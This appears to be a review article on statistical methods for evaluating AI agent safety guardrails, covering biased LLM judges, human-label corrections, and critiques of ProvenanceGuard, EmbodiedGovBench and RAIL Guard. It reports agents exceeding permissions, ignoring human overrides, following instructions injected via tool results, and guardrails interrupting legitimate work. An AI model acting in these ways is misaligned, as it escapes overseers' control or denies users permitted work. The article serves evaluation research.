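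Wording sways some judges. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added text to 600 chatbot replies without changing the replies themselves, and ran eight judges on the replies with and without the added text. Comments that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. The other language-model judges reversed 0.6% or less of theirs. Additions that also made a claim affected GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 about three times as much. Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone in the grading prompt cut its largest error roughly tenfold, so a team can reduce the problem by changing the prompt.

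The effect can be far larger when a judge compares two answers side by side. Models often apologize when they refuse an unsafe request, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether apologies sway judges in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025). According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), they found that surface features like these could flip safety preferences by up to 98%. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting unsafe outputs as stories made several judges more likely to rate them safe.

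A judge that ignores wording can still have different error rates for the safety system and its baselines. If a guardrail stops the blatant failures, the ones that remain are subtler, and the judge will probably miss a larger share of them.

### Two studies that measured the distortion

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. The experiment compared office-assistant agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. To check their judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the researchers had a person label 855 pairs of responses.

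| | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) | 11 points |
| Judge's labels | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) | 20 points |

The judge agreed with the human labels on about 91% of responses, yet it nearly doubled the gap between responses with memory and those without. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses without memory and 16.5% of those with it. In about half of the disagreements, it treated routine office work as a violation. In another fifth, it cited information that did not appear in the response.

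The basic finding that memory makes these agents less safe still holds when the human labels are used. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also argue that the errors don't depend on how much memory has accumulated, so they can't explain why violations rise as memory grows. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't rule out bias in the comparison between memory and no memory. The judge also saw the retrieved memories, so it could tell which condition it was scoring. A guardrail's messages in a log can reveal the condition too. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reduces this risk by withholding the condition labels and the agent's retrieved instructions from the judge.

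Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar distortion in chatbots. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer labeled the unsupported claims. The scorer's F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was high at 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. Some of that spread may be chance, since each prompt had only 48 audited responses. On 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, which could mean no effect. The reference labels came from another language model rather than from people, so the study shows that the result depends on the scorer, but not which scorer was right. Two other comparisons kept their direction under both sets of labels.

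### Six judges and 860 essays

Arawjo's evalstats study of September 2026 includes a demonstration in which careful researchers would have published a false result. It uses 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had already scored all the essays. Their average scores for the four topics were almost the same, between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, and a test for a difference between topics gives p = 0.47.

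Arawjo then rescored the essays with six language models from six providers and averaged their scores. He gave the models examples of human-rated essays on other topics. To validate the models' scores, he compared them with the human scores on 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. The weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.66.

A test for any difference among the four topics in the judges' scores gave p = 0.00019. After Holm's correction, three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. For example, essays on distance learning scored 0.17 points below essays on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). The judges' main errors were overrating essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrating those about distance learning by 0.06 points. These biases are small on a five-point scale, but with 860 essays they were enough to produce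 a p-value well below 0.001.

Arawjo's demonstration shows that a false finding can occur even with six judges, random sampling and a respectable kappa. It doesn't show how often judges produce false findings, because Arawjo picked the four topics for their very close human scores.

A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a second demonstration, with synthetic data, a change to a job interview practice tool improved its written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened it. The judge favored long answers, so its scores showed a difference of −0.08 points, even though its agreement score was 0.83.

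### Why high agreement can be dangerous

In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges, false positives on graded scores often became more common as the judge agreed more closely with people. On 1-to-5 ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when weighted kappa was about 0.80 to 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect", and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the risk kept rising with the correlation between judge and human.

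The likely reason is that random errors hide a small bias. A bias of 0.1 points in favor of one system is lost in the noise when a judge's scores are erratic, but produces a statistically significant difference when the judge is otherwise precise. Correlation doesn't reveal such a bias, because a judge that adds 0.1 to every score for one system still ranks that system's outputs correctly.

The problem is less severe for yes/no labels, which most agent safety evaluations use. False positives fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but not by enough to make a high kappa a reliable safeguard. In one strongly biased scenario, the false-positive rate was about 37% even with a kappa of 0.81.

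### Correcting the judge with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, accepts that the judge is biased and uses a small set of human labels to measure the bias. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) contrasts this with the more common approach of trying to build a better judge. For safe/unsafe labels, a team could apply it like this:

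1. Let the judge label a large number of runs for each system.
2. Draw a random sample of runs from each system, and have both the judge and people label them. The people shouldn't know which system produced a run.
3. In each sample, subtract the human unsafe rate from the judge's. The result estimates the judge's bias on that system.
4. Subtract that bias from the judge's rate on the large set.
5. Calculate a standard error that includes the uncertainty in the bias.

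*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected rate is right on average for any sample size. With independent runs and a separate sample for human labeling, its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (e − b²)/m.

Here p is the share of runs the judge labels unsafe, n is the number of runs in the large set, e is the share of runs the judge labels wrongly, b is the judge's bias, and m is the number of runs that people label.

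In the earlier example of the useless guardrail, the judge scored 2,000 runs per system and the p-value was 0.0016. If people label 200 more runs from each system, they will find on average that the judge's rate is 2 points too high for the baseline and 2 points too low with the guardrail. The corrected rates are 22 − 2 = 20% and 18 + 2 = 20%, so the false improvement disappears.

The standard error of the gap grows from 1.3 points to 3.1. If the team corrected the gap but kept the old standard error, chance errors in the 200 labels would produce p below 0.05 about 42% of the time.

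With only the 400 human labels, 200 per system, the standard error would be 4.0 points. Adding the judge's labels gives the same precision as about 335 human labels per system. But even with unlimited judged runs, the standard error would not fall below about 2.8 points, because the bias estimate would still rest on 200 runs per system. To reach p < 0.001, an improvement would have to be about 10 points after the correction, compared with about 4 on the raw labels.

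On the essays, with 30 human scores per topic, Arawjo's corrected test gave p = 0.31. He repeated the correction with 300 random choices of essays for human scoring, and it found a false difference in 5% of them, the rate expected of a test at the 0.05 threshold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), an independent study of exam questions, also found that a version of the method behaved fairly well in law and engineering. In those subjects, uncorrected judges greatly overestimated the accuracy of both models and, in one comparison, favored the wrong model.

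### What the correction requires

The human labels have to come from a random sample of the runs in the study, because the choice of sample affects how accurate the scorer appears. In Crayton's data, 67% of the scorer's positive labels for one prompt were right in an audit that favored difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced audit. If both systems faced the same tasks, people must label the same sampled tasks for both.

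Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system and doesn't report corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15. He also wants the squared correlation between judge and human scores to be at least 0.4, a level at which adding the judge's scores makes the human labels as informative as roughly 1.5 times as many. Below about 0.2, a team might as well not use the judge. With 30 human labels, 300 judged cases and a squared correlation of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 human labels.

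Thirty labels are too few when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of runs are unsafe and the judge misses half of them. A random sample of 30 runs has a 74% chance of containing none of the misses. If the judge also raises no false alarms in the sample, the method treats the judge as perfect and corrects nothing. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases per system, one false alarm and one miss, so that the calculation keeps some uncertainty. Having people label many more runs would be better for a guardrail with very few failures.

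The evidence for these rules comes from simulations and judged text such as the essays, not from agent transcripts. The evalstats software can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs, so it could not analyze the constructed example, which has five runs per task. For yes/no labels, Arawjo validated only two corrected tests, both t-tests, and the package has no corrected version of McNemar's test. The method also treats human labels as the truth, which is harder to justify for an agent's long record of tool calls than for an essay scored by trained raters.

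### How often judges err on agent transcripts

Language models have become better judges of agent behavior. In *Agent-SafetyBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found GPT-4o too inaccurate as a judge and instead trained a smaller model on 4,000 labeled transcripts. *DailySafe* (2026) used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, though it covers everyday conversations with images rather than agents with tools.

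| Study | Judge | Human-checked transcripts | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-SafetyBench* | GPT-4o | 200 | 75.5% |
| *Agent-SafetyBench* | Its own trained judge | 200 | 91.5% |
| *OpenAgentSafety* | GPT-4.1 | 100 | 61% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | GPT-5.4 | 128 | 85.2% |
| *DailySafe* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 89.7% |

The rows can't be used to rank the judges, because the transcripts differ in difficulty. The figure for *OpenAgentSafety* is low partly because the comparison with human labels used three categories: safe, unsafe, and failed before any danger arose. Human experts labeled 72% of the transcripts unsafe, but the judge labeled only 36% unsafe. It often missed cases where the agent made the tool calls for a harmful request without agreeing to it in words. A guardrail that made an agent talk less about its plans could therefore look effective.

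Human annotators also disagree. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, two annotators read each of 160 transcripts and gave the same label to only 128. The 85.2% in the table covers only those 128 clearer cases.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of violation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found strong agreement on simple questions, such as whether the agent read a file it shouldn't have. Judges struggled when they had to follow an agent's actions through a long log and decide whether the combined effect met the instructions.

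These agreement rates don't show whether a judge errs equally with and without a guardrail. The checks in *Agent-SafetyBench* and *OpenAgentSafety* each used transcripts from a single backbone model, so they also can't show whether the judge errs equally across models.

### Checking the environment instead

Sometimes a team doesn't need an LLM judge. If the attack tries to redirect a payment, a script can check the account records after the run to determine where the money went. Cautious wording from the agent doesn't affect the result. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) scored 50 pop-up attacks by whether the agent's click landed inside the pop-up, and used an LLM judge for its other 250 tasks. In a second experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique fake credentials in an agent's files, then searched its replies, the files it wrote and its tool calls for those exact strings.

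State checks work when researchers can define the harm in advance as a specific event. This is easier for attacks, where the attacker has a known goal, than for an agent's own mistakes. *AgentAuditor* (2025) observes that benchmarks for unintentional failures rely more on language-model scoring. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), LLM judges are the most common method overall because state checks, though reliable, are hard to extend to new kinds of risk. Researchers can also test a guardrail on recorded traces that people have already labeled, as in the evaluation of ProvenanceGuard.

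A state check can also give a different answer from a judge without either being wrong. *OpenAgentSafety* scored seven models both ways:

| Model | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to state checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% |

o3-mini was the least safe of the seven models by the judge's labels, with p < 0.001 against the safest models, but it had the lowest unsafe rate by the state checks. The judge counted harmful attempts, while the state checks counted only harm that had happened, so a less capable agent that attempts harm and fails is rated unsafe by the judge but safe by the state checks. A guardrail that makes an agent clumsier would improve its state-check score for the same reason.

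Scripts can make scoring errors too. The *OpenAgentSafety* team often had to revise a script several times after seeing what agents actually did. For example, a script that searches for the exact text of a planted password will miss it if the agent has encoded it. If a guardrail makes agents encode passwords more often, the script will make more errors on one system than on the other, just as a judge can. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, notes that comparing the final database with the intended one catches failures a judge would miss but can't show where the agent went wrong.

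*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* uses scripts to score violations that can be identified from the tool calls and the environment, and a judge to score those that need interpretation. The unsafe rate excludes runs that neither can resolve, so the researchers track the share of resolved runs separately for each condition. If a guardrail made more runs unresolvable, the unsafe rates with and without it would no longer cover comparable sets of runs.

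## How do published agent safety studies fare on these questions?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that used a test is probably lower, because the figure includes papers that only reported error bars. The review covers benchmarks in general, and recent guardrail papers may do better.

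Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their test items at random. Even a correctly calculated p-value therefore often depends on an assumption of random sampling that the benchmark doesn't meet.

### What reporting guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyze and report results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

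The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Another model with 87 correct answers may therefore be no better. The institute also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and how thoroughly people checked an LLM judge's labels.

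The institute's example compares two models by whether their intervals overlap. This works badly when both systems were tested on the same tasks. Suppose a guardrail cuts unsafe runs from 30 to 20 in 100 without making any safe run unsafe. The two intervals, 22% to 40% and 13% to 29%, overlap, but McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.002. A guardrail paper should report an interval for the difference instead.

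Some of the guidance also doesn't cover guardrail studies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to consider statistical power and to validate automated scoring against human judgments. Its scope excludes agent evaluations, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results, though it notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

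*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws a reporting framework from 52 papers on evaluation practice and applies part of it to about 102,000 published results. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses). For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. These are mostly ordinary model scores, but the findings give a guardrail team another reason to rerun its baselines instead of copying published figures.

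### ProvenanceGuard: the design

ProvenanceGuard is a guardrail that checks whether an agent's proposed action follows from what the user asked for. Yining She, Yiliang Liang and Eunsuk Kang of Carnegie Mellon University present it in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*. Before an action runs, the guardrail puts up to three questions to a language model:

1. Does the chosen tool serve the task?
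2. Does each value, such as an amount of money, come from the user's request or an earlier result?
3. Does the context leave only one reasonable action?

If a user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it, decline it or ask what to do, so the guardrail should block a payment. The model answers the third question without seeing the proposed action, which keeps it from simply justifying that action.

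The researchers tested the guardrail on recorded traces of agents' actions. They took cases from Agent-SafetyBench in which agents tend to act on incomplete information, had GPT-5 generate a trace for each, and labeled 148 of the traces misaligned and 34 aligned by hand. They also took traces from a second benchmark, WorkBench. The agent departed from the expected actions in 62 of these and completed the task at least partly in 326.

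The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with two alternatives. In the main baseline, a model receives the definitions of misalignment in a direct prompt and gives a verdict in one step. In the other, a model makes all the provenance checks at once in response to a single prompt. They ran each method five times on every trace, with 11 backbone models.

| Average over 11 backbone models | Traces | Direct prompt | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
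|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 148 | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench | 62 | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Interventions on aligned traces, Agent-SafetyBench | 34 | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Interventions on successful traces, WorkBench | 326 | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The statistical design is better than in most studies covered so far. The researchers averaged the five runs on each trace before testing, so they didn't count repeated runs as separate observations. They used paired sign-flip tests and applied Holm's correction over the 11 models for each comparison between two methods. The labels come from people or from WorkBench's list of correct actions, rather than from an LLM judge that the guardrail could have influenced.

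### ProvenanceGuard: what the p-values support

On the misaligned traces from Agent-SafetyBench, ProvenanceGuard beat the direct prompt with an uncorrected p < 0.001 for all 11 models. The researchers used 10,000 random sign flips, so the smallest valid p-value was about 0.0001. Holm's correction over 11 models raises that to about 0.0011, so no corrected p-value could have been below 0.001 with this many flips.

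This hardly matters because the gaps are so large. The smallest is on Gemini 3 Flash, where the share of missed traces fell from 17.8% to 1.1%. Even under the least favorable pattern of results that fits those two rates, the gap would be about 4.7 standard errors, for a one-sided p-value of about one in a million.

The paper's two results tables contain 132 tests, one for each combination of 11 models, three pairs of methods, two benchmarks and two measures. The paper applies Holm's correction to 11 tests at a time, which makes 12 separate families. If none of the differences were real and the families were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 46%. If all 132 tests formed one family, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05/132, or 0.00038.

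With the researchers' own correction, 62 of the 132 tests are significant. Four of those have p-values between 0.002 and 0.011 and would not be significant if all 132 tests were corrected as a single family, even with Holm's procedure. The tables report the other 58 only as "<0.001", so readers can't tell which are below the single-family threshold of 0.00038. By the calculation above, all 11 Agent-SafetyBench comparisons with the direct prompt would easily remain significant, but some of the WorkBench results might not. With GPT-5 Mini, for example, the guardrail cut missed traces from 13.9% to 2.9%, a difference of only about seven traces.

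Treating all the tests as a single family is stricter than necessary, because the paper makes separate claims about detection and interventions on each benchmark. But the results from the 11 models aren't 11 independent confirmations of any of these claims, because the models all judged the same traces and come from only four developers.

The WorkBench detection results are much weaker. ProvenanceGuard missed fewer misaligned traces than the direct prompt on nine of the 11 models, and six of those improvements were significant after correction. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, account for more than half of the average improvement.

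The share of missed traces rose from 2.3% to 7.4% with GPT-5 and from 13.1% to 19.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests were one-sided, so they could not flag either increase as harm. The published p-value for GPT-5 is 0.956, but a two-sided test would give roughly 0.09, which isn't significant but is still a reason for concern.

Because the tests are one-sided, they also can't show where ProvenanceGuard did worse, as it probably did in one comparison. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on WorkBench, the full guardrail missed 19.5% of misaligned traces, while the single provenance prompt missed 10.3%. The published p-value of 0.999 implies that a test in the opposite direction would give a p-value of around 0.002, which would probably remain significant after Holm's correction over the 11 models.

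### ProvenanceGuard: how strong is the baseline?

The single provenance prompt is the more informative comparison. It achieves about 70% of the full guardrail's reduction in missed traces on Agent-SafetyBench and 84% on WorkBench. The researchers say that much of the benefit comes from the idea of checking provenance rather than from the three-stage design.

The three stages seem to matter more for avoiding interruptions. On successful WorkBench traces, the single prompt intervened more often than the direct prompt. ProvenanceGuard intervened less often than either on all 11 models, and its reduction relative to the direct prompt was significant on ten. At the average rates, over the 388 WorkBench traces, the direct prompt catches about 42 misaligned traces and interrupts about 102 successful ones, while ProvenanceGuard catches about 50 and interrupts about 42. Some of the successful traces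 began with an ambiguous request, so not every interruption was needless.

ProvenanceGuard also uses more computation. It makes an average of 3.6 model calls per case and costs $0.011, compared with $0.003 for the direct prompt. The researchers didn't test a direct prompt with the same budget, for example by taking a majority vote over several answers. Their data do allow one comparison that favors the baseline on cost, because ProvenanceGuard on GPT-5 Mini is cheaper than the direct prompt on GPT-5:

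| | Direct prompt, GPT-5 | ProvenanceGuard, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 27.3% | 1.2% |
| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Interventions on aligned traces, Agent-SafetyBench | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| Interventions on successful traces, WorkBench | 45.2% | 14.2% |

The system that uses less computation does far better on two of the four measures and about equally well on a third, so the extra computation can't explain the whole improvement.

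The evaluation includes no existing guardrail. The researchers argue that earlier systems address other problems, such as attacks and policy violations, and that the closest one, InferAct, isn't directly comparable because it doesn't define misalignment precisely. That is a fair reason to expect those systems to do poorly on these traces, but the researchers could have tested this by running one. *MAS-Guard* compares its guardrail with five existing guardrail systems, including LlamaFirewall and ToolSafe, and StepGuard's evaluation also included other published systems.

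### ProvenanceGuard: 34 traces and "no significant increase"

The abstract reports no statistically significant increase in unnecessary interventions on aligned traces. This claim is based on the 34 aligned traces from Agent-SafetyBench, where the average rate rose from 10.9% to 14.5%. The rate rose for eight of the 11 models, by an average of 8 percentage points among those eight.

The published p-values imply standard errors of about 5 to 8 points per model. With GPT-5 Mini, the rate rose from 2.9% to 11.2%, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from about −4 to 20 points. Holm's correction makes an increase even harder to detect. At the correction's strictest threshold, the test has 80% power on a typical model only if the true rate rises by about 24 points. On Gemini 3 Flash, the increase of 13.5 points had an uncorrected p-value of 0.041 but was not significant after correction.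 Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the risk of false claims when a team reports an improvement, but here it makes a drawback of the guardrail easier to miss.

The researchers acknowledge that 34 traces are too few and caution against over-interpreting the result. They would need roughly 500 aligned traces to show that the guardrail adds fewer than 5 points of needless interventions on one model.

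Two of the paper's conclusions are well supported. ProvenanceGuard catches far more actions based on incomplete requests than a direct prompt does, and on WorkBench it interrupts successful work much less often. The claim of better detection on WorkBench holds for some backbone models but may be false for the strongest ones. It is still unclear whether the guardrail causes more needless interventions when the request is clear, or whether it would beat an existing guardrail.

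### EmbodiedGovBench: a score that rewards the mechanism

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that tests whether robots stay under control, for example by respecting permissions, obeying human overrides and keeping complete logs. They tested four planning systems on 125 episodes in a household simulator and gave each system a composite score, GovScore, between 0 and 1.

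One system is a simple planner designed only to finish the task. Another is the same planner with a permission checker, a detector for changed conditions, a version checker, a limit on recovery attempts and a logger. The other two imitate published robot planners, SayCan and Code as Policies.

| | Governed planner | Same planner, ungoverned | SayCan-style | Code-as-Policies-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
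| GovScore | 0.944 | 0.577 | 0.723 | 0.636 |
| Unauthorized share of actions | 0% | 34.1% | 4.7% | 34.1% |
| Completeness of permission logs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human overrides detected | 100% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Tasks completed | 69.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.0% |

Qin and colleagues compared the GovScores using Wilcoxon's signed-rank test and called all six differences between pairs of systems "highly significant". They used the Bonferroni threshold for six tests, 0.0083, but gave no p-values in their description of the tests. For SafeHarness, Lin and colleagues reported only the test (a paired bootstrap) and its threshold of 0.05. Reporting more takes little space. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which studies models rather than a safety system, gives both disagreement counts and the p-value for each of its 21 McNemar tests. For example, on one dataset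 Claude Opus 4.6 stopped refusing 228 harmful requests once it had tools, and started refusing 96 others.

The larger problem with the GovScore comparison is that the score gives points for logs and for respecting permissions, and the governed planner has a logger and a permission checker. Systems that can't record permission decisions get zero for recording them in every episode. With enough episodes, a test on such a score will produce a tiny p-value, but it mostly confirms that the governed planner has these components.

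The governed planner leads the SayCan-style system by 0.22 on GovScore. More than half of that lead comes from the accountability component, which covers logs and overrides. About a third comes from handling software upgrades, and only 12% from avoiding unauthorized actions. An ablation that removed only the logger would show how much of the GovScore reflects what the robot does.

Qin and colleagues added the SayCan-style and Code-as-Policies-style planners partly to answer an earlier criticism that the design was circular. But both planners are simplified simulations, so their scores depend partly on settings the researchers chose. The paper also says the Code-as-Policies-style planner detects 40% of changes in running conditions, but its results table gives 88%. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high GovScore predicts safer deployment.

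Governance reduced the number of completed tasks from 112 to 87 out of 125, and the evidence for this loss is clearer than the evidence for the benefit. Even an unpaired test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.0001 if the episodes are independent, so the loss would also qualify as "p < 0.001". Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to the override and recovery episodes, but the override episodes account for 12 of the 25 lost tasks and the recovery episodes for only one. The other 12 were spread over the remaining three kinds of episode. Some of the override losses may be correct behavior, since a robot that obeys an order to stop can't finish its task.

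### RAIL Guard: a strong result on its own score, a mixed one on tool calls

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) test a commercial system that their employer develops. It scores a model's output on eight qualities, such as safety and fairness, and rewrites outputs that score too low. They report that all comparisons of the system's own score on 426 low-scoring texts were significant at p < 0.001.

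As with GovScore, the outcome measure is closely tied to how the system works. The system rewrites a text until its score passes a threshold, and the researchers report that score. With the strongest form of rewriting, 96.9% of the texts reached the threshold, compared with 49.1% when the model tried again without feedback. A separate LLM judge rated the rewritten texts much less useful than the originals (3.65 versus 4.70 out of 5).

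The experiment on agents uses a more independent measure, because three annotators decided beforehand which tool calls were unsafe. Agents built on four models attempted 400 scenarios under four conditions. The text check blocks a tool call if the agent's written output looks unsafe, and the pre-action check examines the proposed call itself.

| Protection | Unsafe tool calls | p-value against no protection | After Holm's correction |
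|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | – | – |
| Text check | 8.1% | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Pre-action check | 7.7% | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Pre-action check and revised plan | 7.1% | 0.007 | 0.021 |

Verma and colleagues write in their abstract that checking tool calls before they run reduces unsafe executions by 33% (p = 0.007), and in their introduction they call the result for the text check "borderline". The direct comparison between the two checks showed no significant difference (p = 0.744), though someone who read only the abstract and introduction could easily conclude that checking the call works better. The 33% reduction belongs to the full system with revised plans, which didn't significantly beat the pre-action check alone either (p = 0.614). Verma and colleagues report both null results in the body of the paper.

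After Holm's correction for the three comparisons against no protection, only the full system's difference remains significant. Which check worked better also depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check cut unsafe calls from 8.0% to 2.4%, while the pre-action check cut them only to 6.8%. The other three models did slightly better with the pre-action check than with the text check.

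The exact p-values help readers work out how much data the result rests on. The results table lists 1,600 runs per condition. With that many independent runs, a drop from 10.6% to 7.1% would have a p-value of about 0.0005, well below the published 0.007. But every unsafe rate for a single model is a multiple of 0.4%, or one in 250, which suggests 250 hazardous scenarios per model and 1,000 runs per condition. With 1,000 runs, the p-value would be about 0.006, close to the published one. The published completion rates are consistent with being measured on the other 600 runs, which were presumably harmless tasks.

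The match also suggests that the researchers used an unpaired test and treated the four models' runs of each scenario as independent. If the correlation between those runs were 0.2, the p-value would rise from 0.007 to about 0.03, although a paired test would probably lower it again.

RAIL Guard supports its claim about task completion better than ProvenanceGuard does. Agents completed 70.2% of tasks without protection and 71.3% with the full system. If each condition had 600 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 6. The abstract's claim of "zero impact" is too strong, but the result would have passed a non-inferiority test if the researchers had set a 5-point margin beforehand.

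### Two judges with the same p-value

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) studies guardrails that come with a mathematical guarantee. One experiment tests whether LLM judges notice where an instruction came from, using 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in the first case and from an untrusted tool result in the second. A judge should rate the second case as more dangerous. A score of 0.5 means the judge can't tell the cases apart, and 1 means it always can.

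A judge with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967 and one with 3 billion scored 0.561, both with p < 0.001 after Holm's correction. The smaller judge's score and confidence interval are consistent with it ranking 15 pairs correctly and giving both cases the same rating in the other 108. Such a judge would be nearly useless as a guardrail, but 15 correct rankings and no incorrect ones would give a p-value of 0.00006.

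The result was less clear when the researchers used the better judge to protect an agent. A light policy based on the 7-billion-parameter judge intervened in 12% of cases and showed no significant effect across the benchmark's groups of tasks (p = 0.09). In a separate test of the guarantee at its 0.05 setting, every judge's threshold amounted to blocking everything.
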